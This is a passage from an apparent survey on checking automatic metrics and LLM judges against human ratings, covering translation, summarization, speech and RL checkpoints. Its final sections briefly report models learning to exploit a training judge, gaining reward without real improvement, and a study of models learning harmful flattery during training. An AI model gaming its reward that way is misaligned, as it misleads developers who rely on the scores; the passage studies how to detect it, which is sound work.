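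There is also a strong case for the overall correlation, because many tasks have no reliable verifier, and a metric that catches serious errors can save people a lot of work even if it cannot rank good outputs. *AI Meets Mathematics Education* (2026) compared an LLM's assessments of answers for a large mathematics class with those of instructors. They agreed in only 55.3% of cases across correctness, relevance and completeness. But for correctness, the model marked an answer wrong that instructors considered fully correct in only 6.7% of cases, and the reverse happened in 4%. The researchers suggest using such a model to remove clearly unacceptable answers and leaving finer judgements to instructors. A validation sample containing only correct answers would not show how well the model can do this.

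Training can also change which outputs are correct. When Petrov and colleagues strongly urged models to write concise proofs, the typical model's conciseness rating rose by more than 1,100 points, but its accuracy fell by 10.9 percentage points, and one model's fell by 31.7. The shortened proofs often skipped important steps. A sample of only correct proofs would leave out these failures, and conciseness might then appear to agree well with human preferences. The experiment changed the models' instructions and did not train them, but a reward for conciseness could create the same pressure. Adding a separate correctness check to the reward would counteract that pressure only to the extent that the check could detect missing steps.

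Neither correlation fully predicts how useful a metric will be as a reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that ranking accuracy counts all misrankings as equally harmful, although some have little effect on training or even help. The paper develops versions of ranking accuracy that weight errors by their likely harm. These usually predicted how well trained models performed better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

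Developers also need to be clear about what "correct" means in their sample. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a collection by Yang and colleagues of 1,988 program repairs, all produced by one repair tool and all passing the available tests. Only 83 of them, about 4%, were labelled correct, and the rest did not properly fix the program. A developer who took passing the tests to mean a repair was correct would have mistaken this for a sample in which every output was correct.

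Yang and colleagues used the collection to re-evaluate nine automatic methods for recognizing correct repairs. Methods based on similarity or on training data did worse on this collection than on the repairs used in earlier evaluations, and methods that run the program rejected some complex repairs that were correct. A correlation found in one population of outputs may therefore not hold in another, even if all the outputs in both passed the same kind of test.

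## Comparing only the best systems: translation, summarization and speech

A new translation, summarization or speech system usually has to beat the best existing ones, so researchers need metrics that can rank strong systems. In all three fields, they have found that metrics often agree less with human judgements when only the best systems are compared. The metrics may be worse at judging strong outputs, but the best systems are also few and similar, which would make the correlation with human judgements lower and less stable for any metric. The data are detailed enough to help separate these explanations, although most of the translation and summarization results date from 2019 to 2022, and the systems and leading metrics have changed since then.

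### The top translation systems at WMT 2019

At WMT in 2019, people rated translations from 0 to 100, and the organizers averaged the ratings for each system. Across all the systems for a language pair, metrics that use a reference translation generally had a Pearson correlation above 0.8 with these averages. The organizers then recalculated the correlation for only the best N systems, gradually lowering N to four. In 7 of 18 language pairs, the correlation fell towards zero or became negative.

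*Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) examined whether the correlation falls when only the best systems are compared because metrics fail on strong systems. If so, the fall should be clearest in the language pairs with the strongest systems. In four pairs, the best systems were close to human quality. The correlation fell for German to English and English to German, stayed about the same for English to Russian, and rose for English to Chinese. It also fell for English to Kazakh, where even the best systems were far from human quality.

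Lowering N also shrinks the sample. To keep its size constant, Mathur and colleagues slid a window of four or eight systems along the ranking from worst to best. Windows of four gave very unstable correlations. For German to English, BLEU had a correlation of 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for the top four, although the two windows shared three systems. Windows of eight were steadier, and neither size showed a consistent decline in correlation as system quality rose.

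Such jumps are unsurprising with four systems. If a metric were unrelated to quality and its scores followed a bell curve, every value of r from −1 to 1 would be equally likely, so one group in ten would have a correlation above 0.9 or below −0.9. A good metric can also have a negative correlation in so small a sample. By the formula for range restriction, a correlation of 0.9 over all systems falls to about 0.71 in the top quarter. If 0.71 is the true value, about one in eleven samples of four systems will have a negative correlation, so over 18 language pairs each metric would get one or two by chance.

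This weakens the claim that metrics fail on strong systems, but does not show that they are reliable there. Mathur and colleagues concluded that the usual 10 to 15 systems per language pair were too few to tell whether metrics become less reliable as systems improve. They suggested that the correlation depends on how close in quality the systems in a group are, which a window of fixed size does not control. They also cite a 2019 study by Fomicheva and Specia that found the opposite pattern for single sentences, where metrics distinguished better between good translations than between bad ones.

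### Systems far from the rest

A few unusually bad systems can make the correlation over all systems misleadingly high. Mathur and colleagues looked for such outliers with a method that the outliers barely affect. They measured each system's distance from the median human score, took the median of those distances, and multiplied it by 1.483 to make it comparable to a standard deviation. They counted a system as an outlier if its distance was more than 2.5 times the result. They used only human scores because a system whose metric score is badly wrong is important evidence about the metric. Twelve of the 18 language pairs had at least one outlier.

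English to German had 22 systems, two of them outliers. YiSi-1 and ESIM compare the meaning of a translation with that of a reference, and chrF measures the overlap of character sequences. YiSi-2 compares the translation with the source text instead of a reference.

| Metric | r with all 22 systems | r without the two outliers |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| chrF | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 |
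| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |

A narrower range can explain the first four rows. If removing the outliers reduced the standard deviation of the human scores to 36% of what it was, the restriction formula predicts correlations of 0.82 for BLEU, 0.87 for chrF, and 0.93 for ESIM and YiSi-1. For YiSi-2 it predicts about 0.64, far from the actual −0.01. YiSi-2 gave one very bad system a low score but could not rank the others. The 36% is simply the value that fits the first four rows, and no single value fits as well for English to Kazakh, which had only 11 systems.

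The outliers also hid differences between metrics. With all 22 systems included, BLEU seemed almost as good as YiSi-1, but without the outliers it was clearly worse.

Removing outliers can also make a metric look better than it is. For Gujarati to English, most metrics scored a bad system too highly, and leaving that system out raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97. A developer who saw only the 0.97 would not know about the error. YiSi-2 had a similar error for English to Russian, and its correlation went from −0.77 to 0.13 when the outlier was removed. Reporting correlations with and without outliers keeps readers from being misled by either value alone.

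### How WMT evaluates metrics now

WMT no longer ranks metrics by Pearson's r. In 2025 it used pairwise accuracy with tie calibration for single outputs and soft pairwise accuracy for whole systems (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*). Soft pairwise accuracy accounts for how certain each comparison is. For every pair of systems, it calculates one p-value from the human ratings and another from the metric's scores, and gives more credit the closer the two are. If two systems are almost equal and the p-values are 0.45 and 0.55, ordinary pairwise accuracy counts a complete error because the values fall on opposite sides of 0.5, but the soft version gives a score of 0.90. An extreme outlier also has no more influence than any other system that clearly differs from the rest.

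To keep the range of quality wide, the organizers included about 20 varied systems for each language pair, chose source texts that were hard to translate, and showed raters only the half of the texts on which the systems' translations differed most. The results therefore show how well metrics rank a varied group of systems, and a metric could do worse at ranking only the best ones.

Over the 14 language pairs with reference translations, GPT-4.1 as an LLM judge had the highest soft pairwise accuracy, at 0.849, compared with 0.770 for BLEU. A control that saw only the source text, and so could not compare translations, scored 0.509. For single outputs, simpler metrics did better. YiSi-1 had the highest accuracy, at 0.558, and GPT-4.1 had 0.489. This surprised the organizers, who did not find a definite cause.

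The choice of systems still affected the results. In an analysis of translation systems that had been tuned to score well on metrics, the organizers recalculated soft pairwise accuracy on a selected set of systems. The accuracy of COMET-22, a metric trained on human ratings, rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BLEU's stayed at about 0.77.

WMT (2026) added a task suited to strong systems, in which metrics must identify translations with no errors. The task scores metrics with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is Pearson's r for two sets of yes-or-no labels. This coefficient also depends on the sample. Suppose a metric recognizes 80% of error-free translations and 80% of flawed ones. Its coefficient is 0.60 if half of the translations are error-free, but only 0.31 if 95% are.

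### Strong summarization systems

For years, summarization researchers validated metrics on data from TAC, a series of evaluations that began in 2008. In 2019, Peyrard observed that most of the TAC summaries were worse than those of newer systems, and that metrics gave strongly conflicting results for higher-scoring summaries. A metric's good result on TAC might therefore not apply to the systems that researchers were comparing.

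To test this, Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, collected new human ratings of summaries that 25 leading systems had produced for 100 news articles. Eleven systems were extractive, meaning they copied sentences from the article, and 14 were abstractive, meaning they wrote new ones. The researchers broke each reference summary into short facts, about ten on average, and crowdworkers marked which facts each system's summary contained. The researchers then calculated Pearson's r between metric and human scores for the best k systems.

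The effect of lowering k depended on the kind of system:

- Among abstractive systems, ROUGE-2 kept a high correlation at every k.
- Among extractive systems, the correlations of three versions of ROUGE and one other metric rose as k fell.
- When both kinds were combined, the correlations of all the metrics fell, and some became negative at small values of k.

The strength of the systems alone cannot explain this pattern, because the combined group contained the same systems as the separate ones. A likely reason is that metrics score extractive and abstractive systems differently. A few extra points for copied sentences do no harm within either group, but in a combined group they can put a worse extractive system above a better abstractive one, especially when the two are close in quality. BLEU may have had a similar problem. Mathur and colleagues note that its correlation with human ratings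 of English–German translation was low for most of 2006 to 2012, possibly because strong systems based on hand-written rules tended to get low BLEU scores.

Bhandari and colleagues did not test these changes for significance because they had so few systems. Small samples are a less convincing explanation for their result on the older TAC 2009 data, where ROUGE-2 had a negative correlation for every k below 50. JS-2, which compares how often pairs of words occur, was reliable for the top systems on the same data, so the problem seems to have been specific to ROUGE-2.

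In a follow-up the same year, *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, Bhandari and colleagues repeated Peyrard's experiments. They found that metrics disagreed about summaries from any narrow range of scores, whether high or low. The summaries in a narrow range are probably too similar to rank easily.

Some benchmarks avoid this problem by adding weak models. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (Dai, Karimi and Fang, 2024) describes a benchmark whose creators included summaries from models trained for only 250 steps to ensure that quality varied. A high correlation on such data can overstate how well a metric ranks strong summaries.

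### Pairs of systems with similar scores

A researcher often needs to know whether a small gain on a metric means that a new system is better. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) surveyed recent papers and found that new systems beat earlier ones by an average of 0.5 points on ROUGE-1, which measures the overlap of single words. They calculated Kendall's tau using only pairs of systems with similar metric scores. The table shows results for pairs that differed by less than 0.5 points on ROUGE-1 and for the closest 20% of pairs on BERTScore. REALSumm is the data set that Bhandari and colleagues collected.

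| Metric and data set | Tau for all pairs | Tau for close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1, SummEval | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| ROUGE-1, REALSumm | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| BERTScore, SummEval | 0.77 | 0.42 |

These figures rest on very few comparisons. The 16 systems in SummEval make 120 pairs, so the closest 20% are 24 pairs. Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.08 means that ROUGE-1 ordered about 13 of them correctly and 11 incorrectly. BERTScore's tau of 0.42 means that it ordered about 17 correctly and 7 incorrectly.

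Any metric will do worse on pairs that it scores almost equally. If the systems' scores are normally distributed, a metric with a tau of 0.45 over all pairs should have a tau of about 0.09 on the fifth of pairs it scores most closely. ROUGE-1's 0.08 on SummEval is therefore not evidence that it has special difficulty with similar systems. For BERTScore, the same calculation gives 0.26, lower than the actual 0.42, but the difference is only about two pairs.

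A half-point gain in ROUGE-1 was still almost no evidence that people would prefer the new system, yet published papers typically reported gains of this size. Mathur and colleagues found a similar problem in translation. Researchers who accept only gains large enough to be trustworthy reject many real improvements, but accepting smaller gains lets in many false ones.

Human ratings are also least reliable for close pairs of systems. Deutsch and colleagues estimated that human rankings of the systems based on two random samples of 100 articles would correlate with a tau of 0.80 to 0.85. About 8% to 10% of pairs would therefore change order, probably mostly close ones. Some apparent metric errors may be errors in the human ranking.

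### A real failure in grammatical error correction

In *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction*, Kobayashi, Mita and Komachi (2024) used sliding windows to study metrics for systems that correct mistakes in English learners' essays. Three native speakers judged the corrections of 12 neural systems. As in translation, the Pearson correlations of most metrics varied between positive and negative across windows of four systems and were more stable across windows of eight.

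However, some metrics were much steadier than others. GLEU, a standard metric based on word overlap, often had a correlation near zero or negative. SOME and IMPARA, which use trained language models, kept fairly high correlations. Kobayashi and colleagues compared all three with the same human ratings of the same systems, so the small windows do not fully explain GLEU's poor results.

The researchers then added unusual texts to the comparison of the 12 systems. One addition was the uncorrected essays, which the raters ranked last. Another was a pair of fluent rewrites, one by human experts and one by GPT-3.5, which the raters ranked first and second. The table shows Pearson's r for these metrics and for M² and ERRANT, which check individual edits against reference corrections.

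| Metric | 12 systems | With uncorrected essays | With fluent rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| M² | 0.79 | 0.93 | −0.24 |
| ERRANT | 0.70 | 0.93 | −0.50 |
| GLEU | 0.85 | 0.96 | −0.04 |
| SOME | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| IMPARA | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

Both additions widened the range of human scores, so both should have raised the correlation of a metric that tracked quality throughout that range. Adding the uncorrected essays raised the correlation for all five metrics. Adding the rewrites raised it only for SOME and IMPARA, and made the correlations for M², ERRANT and GLEU negative. Those three metrics give low scores to good rewrites that differ from the reference corrections, and adding more references helped only a little. Range restriction cannot explain this failure on the best outputs, because the rewrites widened the range.

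### Listeners who stretch the scale

When a sample contains only strong systems, the human ratings can change too. In speech research, listeners usually rate recordings from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good), and researchers average the ratings into a mean opinion score. Range-equalizing bias is listeners' tendency to use the whole scale whatever the quality of the recordings. Because of it, a good voice can get a low score if all the others in the test are better.

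Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) measured this effect in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*. They took 187 systems from an earlier test, including some recordings of natural speech, and ranked them by their original scores. They then ran new tests with about the top 50%, 25%, 12% and 6%, using recordings from the original test. Each listener heard only one of these selections.

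In the original test, no recording from the top 11 systems received a 1. When listeners heard only those 11, they gave many 1s, although high ratings were still more common than low ones, so they did not stretch the scale completely. The largest fall in a system's average was 1.28 points, and each of the other new tests had a system that fell by about a point. Luck in the original test cannot explain falls this large. Each system had 304 ratings, so if single ratings had a standard deviation of about one point, the random error in its average would be only about 0.06.

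The new tests also showed more differences between the best systems. The table covers the same 11 systems, which make 55 pairs, in all five tests.

| Systems in the test | Significant differences among the top 11 | Spearman's rho with their original scores |
|---|---|---|
| 187 (original test) | 2 | – |
| 93 | 11 | 0.83 |
| 46 | 17 | 0.68 |
| 23 | 25 | 0.63 |
| 11 | 25 | 0.31 |

More ratings do not explain the whole increase, because the test with 93 systems had only 128 ratings per system and still found more differences than the original. The correction for multiple comparisons may explain part of it, since it is stricter when a test includes more pairs. The order of the 11 systems changed a lot, but the only systems that swapped places were ones that had not differed significantly in the original test. A metric that reproduced the original order perfectly would therefore have had a rho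 of only 0.31 with the final order.

Range-equalizing bias can partly offset range restriction. If listeners spread similar systems further apart on the scale, the real differences become larger relative to random rating errors, so correlations within that test are more reliable. But the scores are no longer comparable with those from other tests. Cooper and Yamagishi point out that Tacotron 2, a speech system, scored 4.53 in its original 2018 paper, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. The tests differed in many other ways, but stronger competition may partly explain the decline. Similarly, if separate groups rated a model's early and late outputs, their average scores could hide real progress.

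### Predicting the ratings of the best voices

The VoiceMOS Challenge, a competition for metrics that predict listeners' ratings, used these new tests in 2024. In *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked entrants to predict ratings from the tests of the top 25% and top 12% of systems. Entrants could train on the original ratings and other data. Because the new ratings were already public, the organizers did not tell entrants where they came from.

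The baseline in the 2024 challenge was a metric trained on the original ratings. It used the same method as the best baseline in the 2022 challenge, which covered the full range of systems. *Advancing Speech Quality Assessment Through Scientific Challenges and Open-source Activities* (Huang, 2025) reports that the 2022 baseline had a system-level rho of 0.921. The table shows the 2024 baseline's results on the new ratings next to those of the two leading entrants, T05 and T06. The last row, from *The T05 System for the VoiceMOS Challenge 2024* (Baba, Nakata and colleagues, 2024), shows how well the original human ratings predicted the new ones.

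| Predictor | Rho, top 25% (46 systems) | Rho, top 12% (23 systems) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.745 | 0.609 |
| T05 | 0.940 | 0.788 |
| T06 | 0.943 | 0.952 |
| Original human ratings | 0.679 | 0.702 |

Range restriction alone could explain most of the baseline's decline. Starting from 0.92, the formula gives about 0.75 for the top 25% and 0.71 for the top 12%. The further drop to 0.609 may be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval with 23 systems runs from 0.23 to 0.83.

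The baseline also agreed with the new listeners about as well as the original listeners did. It had learned to predict the original ratings, which were a poor predictor of how a new group would rank the best systems. Its lower correlation therefore reflects the ratings it learned from as much as the method.

One metric, T06, ranked the best systems very well. Its confidence interval for the top 12% runs from 0.87 to 0.98, entirely above the baseline's. T06 combines a trained model's prediction with the ratings of the most similar recordings in its training data, and its developers said they used only the challenge's training data. The T05 team ran its own listening test on the top half of the systems and used the results for training. In later experiments, Baba and colleagues found that ratings from such a test improved predictions.

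T06 may be a much better metric, but its correlations are probably also high because the new listeners measured differences between the best systems more precisely than the original listeners had. Under the restriction formula, a correlation of 0.94 in the top 25% would correspond to about 0.98 over the full range, while the best entrant in 2022 reached only 0.939.

Some kinds of system were harder to rank than others. Hybrids, which join pieces of recorded speech with the help of a statistical model, made up 6 of the 23 systems in the top 12%, but 3 of the 5 systems that entrants most often misplaced. As with extractive and abstractive summaries, a metric's errors may depend on how a system produces its output as well as on the output's quality.

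In 2025, the organizers renamed the challenge AudioMOS and made the listening test's effect on ratings part of it. Entrants received ratings from tests that each used a single audio sampling rate and had to predict the ratings from a test that mixed all the rates. Every team beat the baseline, but Huang reports that many participants questioned the design because it included so few speech systems.

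## Computing agreement across training checkpoints

Developers who collect ratings from several checkpoints can calculate four correlations from the same data, and a metric can look good on one and useless on another. Suppose people rate eight outputs for each of 50 prompts at each of ten checkpoints, and a metric scores the same 4,000 outputs.

- The pooled correlation uses all 4,000 outputs at once.
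- The within-checkpoint correlation compares only outputs from the same checkpoint.
- The within-prompt correlation compares only outputs for the same prompt.
- The between-checkpoint correlation has ten points, one for each checkpoint's average metric score and average rating.

The within-checkpoint correlation is the correlation between scores and ratings after subtracting each checkpoint's averages from them. The within-prompt correlation uses each prompt's averages instead. Subtracting the averages for each prompt at each checkpoint comes closest to how reinforcement learning uses the scores.

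### What the pooled correlation mixes together

Take two checkpoints with equal numbers of outputs, and measure everything in standard deviations within a checkpoint. Let w be the correlation within each checkpoint, d₁ the gap between their average metric scores and d₂ the gap between their average ratings. Then

pooled r = (w + d₁d₂/4) / √[(1 + d₁²/4)(1 + d₂²/4)]

If w is zero and both gaps are 2, the pooled r is 1/√(2 × 2), or 0.5. The metric cannot rank outputs within either checkpoint, and the whole correlation comes from the later checkpoint being better on both measures. With gaps of 3, the pooled r would be 0.69.

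A pooled r of about 0.5 can also come from a metric with the opposite strengths, one that ranks each checkpoint's outputs well but rises between checkpoints when human ratings do not. If w is 0.7 and the average metric score rises by 2 while the average rating stays the same, the formula gives 0.49.

Mixing different systems in a sample has the same effect. In *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, Haznitrama and Oh (2026) used an LLM judge to check ten systems' translations of film dialogue against yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the tone suited the speakers. Over about 56,000 translations, four translation metrics had Spearman correlations of 0.30 to 0.53 with the share of criteria met. Within each of the two strongest systems, the correlations were close to zero, with margins of error of at most 0.03, so small samples cannot explain the drop.

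The translations' narrow range of quality probably explains some of the weak agreement. Even among the quarter of Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations that a metric scored lowest, 62% to 70% met at least 90% of the criteria. The metrics were also compared with an LLM judge rather than a human panel, but native speakers agreed with 75% of the judge's verdicts, about as often as they agreed with one another.

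A correlation pooled across models can also be weak evidence for comparisons between models. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker, 2026) used an LLM judge to rank 20 models on how well they filled gaps in stories. On 300 randomly chosen passages, the judge's scores had average rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.56 with those of two annotators. But the paper's headline result compares model averages, with a 2-billion-parameter model scoring 4.02 out of 5 and a 70-billion-parameter model scoring 3.71. The 300 passages include only about 15 per model. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about one point, the average of 15 has a standard error of 0.26, almost as large as the gap between those two models, so the validation could not show whether the judge favoured one model's style.

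The choice of level can change whether a metric seems to work. *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018) found that every correlation between automatic metrics and human ratings was significant for single sentences, at 0.49 to 0.73, but only one was significant for system averages from the same data.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, validated the judge they used to track how far models had learned to give users harmful encouragement or flattery during training. The three researchers rated 150 responses without knowing the model, the training step or the judge's score. The judge's rank correlation with the average of two raters was 0.83, compared with 0.82 for the third rater. The judge gave harmful advice milder scores than the researchers did, so they relied on it for relative changes during training but not for absolute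 levels.

That distinction is sensible, but the correlation only partly supports it. The researchers had chosen responses with a wide range of judge scores, which raises r. A high r also does not show that the judge was equally lenient at every stage. If the judge became more lenient as responses became more harmful, its scores would understate the change. Comparing the average gap between the judge's and raters' scores at early and late steps would test this.

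### Choosing the best answer to a prompt

Metrics are often used for best-of-n selection, in which a model writes several answers to a prompt and the one with the highest metric score is chosen. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four answers from versions of the Llama model. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with reference scores stored in the data set rather than with new human ratings.

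Over all the answers, r was 0.47. Landesberg then let the judge choose one answer per prompt and calculated

recovery = (judge's choice − random choice) / (best choice − random choice)

where each term is an average reference score. Recovery was 21.0%, so the judge captured about a fifth of the gain that perfect selection would have achieved. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time.

This is because most of the agreement was about prompts rather than answers. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Within prompts, r was only 0.27. The overall r is a weighted sum of the between-prompt and within-prompt correlations. The weight on the within-prompt correlation is the square root of the product of the two within-prompt shares of variance, √(0.26 × 0.19), or 0.22, so that correlation contributed only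 0.06 of the 0.47. With the same agreement about prompts, a judge would still have had an r of 0.41 if it ranked the four answers at random, and at most 0.63 if it ranked them perfectly.

If both scores are normally distributed within prompts, recovery (the share of the possible gain captured by picking the highest metric score) equals the within-prompt correlation, r. Landesberg's results for five judges on 500 of the prompts come close to this.

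| Judge | Pooled r | Within-prompt r | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

But the rule can fail badly. In two other tests, where the reference was a stronger LLM judge, the within-prompt r was 0.29 but recovery was only about 2%. One of these tests, with a pooled r of 0.70, is the closest to ordinary use because all four answers came from the same model, but it had only 24 prompts. Developers who plan to select outputs with a metric should measure recovery directly.

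Ties were part of the problem in the main test. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. When Landesberg asked it to compare two answers directly, on 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4% and recovery rose from 21% to 61%. About 500 of those pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, which raised both recovery figures. In smaller tests that compared every pair among four answers, direct comparison did worse than separate scores, with recovery of 12% against 26% for GPT-4.1-mini and 69% against 80% for GPT-5. Direct comparison is therefore worth testing against separate scores before relying on it.

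Adding the unhelpful answers to the main sample raised the pooled r from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at separating the other four.

Landesberg used a fixed judge to select among finished answers and did not train any models. In reinforcement learning, a weak within-prompt correlation should make learning slower or noisier for the same reason, but these results do not show by how much.

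### Checkpoint averages that all rise

The between-checkpoint correlation is often the highest of the four, but it is often the weakest evidence that a metric measures quality. If training works, average quality rises at nearly every checkpoint, and so does anything else that training steadily increases, such as average answer length. Even the checkpoint number, which doesn't depend on the outputs, has a rank correlation of 1 with average quality if quality rises at every checkpoint. This makes the checkpoint number a good baseline. If a metric orders the checkpoints no better than their numbers do, the correlation is no evidence that the metric measures quality.

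Successive checkpoints also resemble each other (autocorrelation). In 1926, Udny Yule showed that unrelated autocorrelated series often have strong correlations, which he called nonsense correlations. One of his examples was the random walk, a series in which each value is the last one plus a random step. For two long, independent random walks, r has a standard deviation of nearly 0.5 (Ernst, Shepp and Wyner, 2017), compared with about 0.04 for 500 independent pairs of values. *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation* (2023) therefore warns that r cannot test whether two random walks are related. *Revisiting Simpson's Paradox* (2016) attributes the error to treating a time series as a random sample.

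Saving more checkpoints from the same run may not help. For random walks, the spread of r does not shrink as the series gets longer, according to *Asymptotics of Yule's nonsense correlation for Ornstein-Uhlenbeck paths* (2025). Other measures of association have the same problem. *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* (2026) studies it for rank correlation, and *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) studies it for distance correlation, which also detects curved relations.

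Correlating the changes from one checkpoint to the next is a better test because it removes a steady rise that both series share. If the metric tracks quality, its larger gains should come where ratings improve most. However, this correlation is less precise. Twelve checkpoints give 11 pairs of changes, and an r of 0.6 across them has a 95% interval of 0.00 to 0.88. Each change also contains rating errors from two checkpoints, so it helps to compare checkpoints that are far apart and to rate many outputs from each.

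Separate training runs add more independent evidence than extra checkpoints from the same run. Runs in which quality fell at some point are the most informative, because a metric that merely rises with training would not show the fall.

A combined quality score can hide such a fall. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used LLM judges to score emotional-support conversations from 1 to 10 on nine qualities. Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, the combined score fell by only 0.32 points, but the score for knowing when not to give advice fell by 2.44. These were two released models, not checkpoints of one run, but the same averaging could hide a loss between checkpoints. Developers who care about several qualities should compare ratings with metric scores separately for each one.

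### Why r can fall when the metric is as good as before

Range restriction can lower a within-checkpoint correlation during successful training. To see by how much, suppose

human rating = intercept + slope × metric score + residual

where the residual is whatever the metric score does not predict. If s is the standard deviation of the metric scores, then

r = slope × s / √(slope² × s² + residual variance)

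With a slope of 1 and a residual standard deviation of 1, r is 0.71 when s is 1, 0.45 when s is 0.5, and 0.24 when s is 0.25. The line and the errors around it are the same in all three cases, but the metric is less useful for ranking the last set of outputs.

The spread can shrink quickly. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) reports that, during one reinforcement learning run, the share of same-task pairs that an LLM judge rated as equal rose from about 0.5 to 0.75 within 50 steps. The judge may have missed differences within some of those pairs.

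A study should therefore report the slope, the intercept, the residual standard deviation and the standard deviations of both sets of scores along with r. Readers can then predict how a narrower range of scores should affect r. If the early checkpoint had a slope of 1 and a residual standard deviation of 1, and s has since fallen to 0.5, they should expect an r near 0.45, and an r of 0.2 would need another explanation.

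A harmless narrowing leaves the slope exactly unchanged only if it acts through the metric scores. In training, true quality becomes more uniform, while the metric's random errors stay the same size and so make up more of its variance. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the metric and the raters each add independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The slope and r are then both 0.80. If the standard deviation of true quality halves, both fall to 0.50, although neither the metric nor the raters have become less accurate.

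When the metric and the ratings use the same scale, using the differences between them avoids this problem. In that example, the difference between an output's metric score and its rating averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.71, before and after the narrowing. A change in either number would suggest a cause other than more uniform quality.

### Finding the cause of a lower correlation

The correlation r can fall because the spread has narrowed, the metric has changed, the model has learned to exploit the metric, or the ratings come from different people or a different procedure. The table shows four ways r can fall from 0.71 to 0.55, starting from a checkpoint with average scores of zero.

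| What changed | Metric SD | Rating SD | Slope | Intercept | Residual SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (r = 0.71) | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Outputs became more alike | 0.66 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| A judge update added random error | 1.28 | 1.41 | 0.61 | 0 | 1.18 |
| A fifth of outputs gained 2 undeserved metric points | 1.28 | 1.41 | 0.61 | −0.24 | 1.18 |
| Raters became less careful | 1.00 | 1.81 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.51 |

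The correlation is the same in the last four rows. The other numbers distinguish most of these rows, but they can't always distinguish a changed metric from an exploited one. If the judge update had also raised every score by 0.4 points, its row would match the exploitation row exactly. To tell these two cases apart, developers need to rescore a stored set of early outputs with the current metric. Similarly, having people rate some early outputs again can show whether the raters have changed.

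| Cause | Pattern in the late sample | Early outputs scored again | Early outputs rated again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower spread | Both standard deviations fall, while the line and the residual spread change little | Same scores | Same ratings |
| Metric drift | The intercept shifts, scores bunch together, or the slope falls as residuals grow | Different scores | Same ratings |
| Exploitation | Metric scores rise more than ratings, so new outputs fall below the old line | Same scores | Same ratings |
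| Change in raters | The average, spread or residuals of the ratings change, while metric scores do not | Same scores | Different ratings |

"Same" here means the same within random error, and a real run may combine several causes. For example, if nearly all outputs exploit the metric, its scores cluster near the maximum and their standard deviation falls, which looks like a narrower spread. In that case, the position of the new outputs relative to the old line is a better guide to the cause than the standard deviation.

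Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared old and new versions of three LLM judges on machine learning research proposals. The new Qwen judge was more lenient by a third of a standard deviation, mainly because of a shift in the intercept. The new Mistral judge gave 93% of proposals the same score but still wrote specific comments on each one, so a developer who read only the comments would not have noticed the problem. Zhang and Yang recommend recalibrating a judge whose scores have only shifted, rescoring everything if the order has changed, and withholding a judge whose scores have bunched together. About 200 test scores were enough to identify which of these had happened.

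Developers can also cause drift on purpose. When the *CogEvol* team made its judge stricter, scores for interactive pages fell by about 25 points. The team rescored every earlier model whenever the reward changed and never compared scores from different versions of the reward. Faults elsewhere in the evaluation can have similar effects. A bug had sent models a general template instead of the requested topic, and once it was fixed, the apparent gain from two training runs fell from 11.6 points to 4.8.

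**Exploitation.** The training judge's scores alone may not reveal that a model is exploiting the judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), all the trained models reached almost the highest possible reward, and only a stronger judge's scores showed which had improved. Exploitation is easier to check for on tasks with known answers. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared rewards with an answer key for all 25,600 responses in each run, and the gap between them stayed flat.

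When a judge's verdicts change during training, the judge's behaviour may have changed, or only the outputs it scores. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) reports that a judge of generated clothing images marked 14% of its criteria as failed early in training, 3% when reward peaked and 19% at the end, and concludes that the judge was treating images of similar quality differently. Scoring a fixed set of images at each stage would show whether the judge's behaviour had changed.

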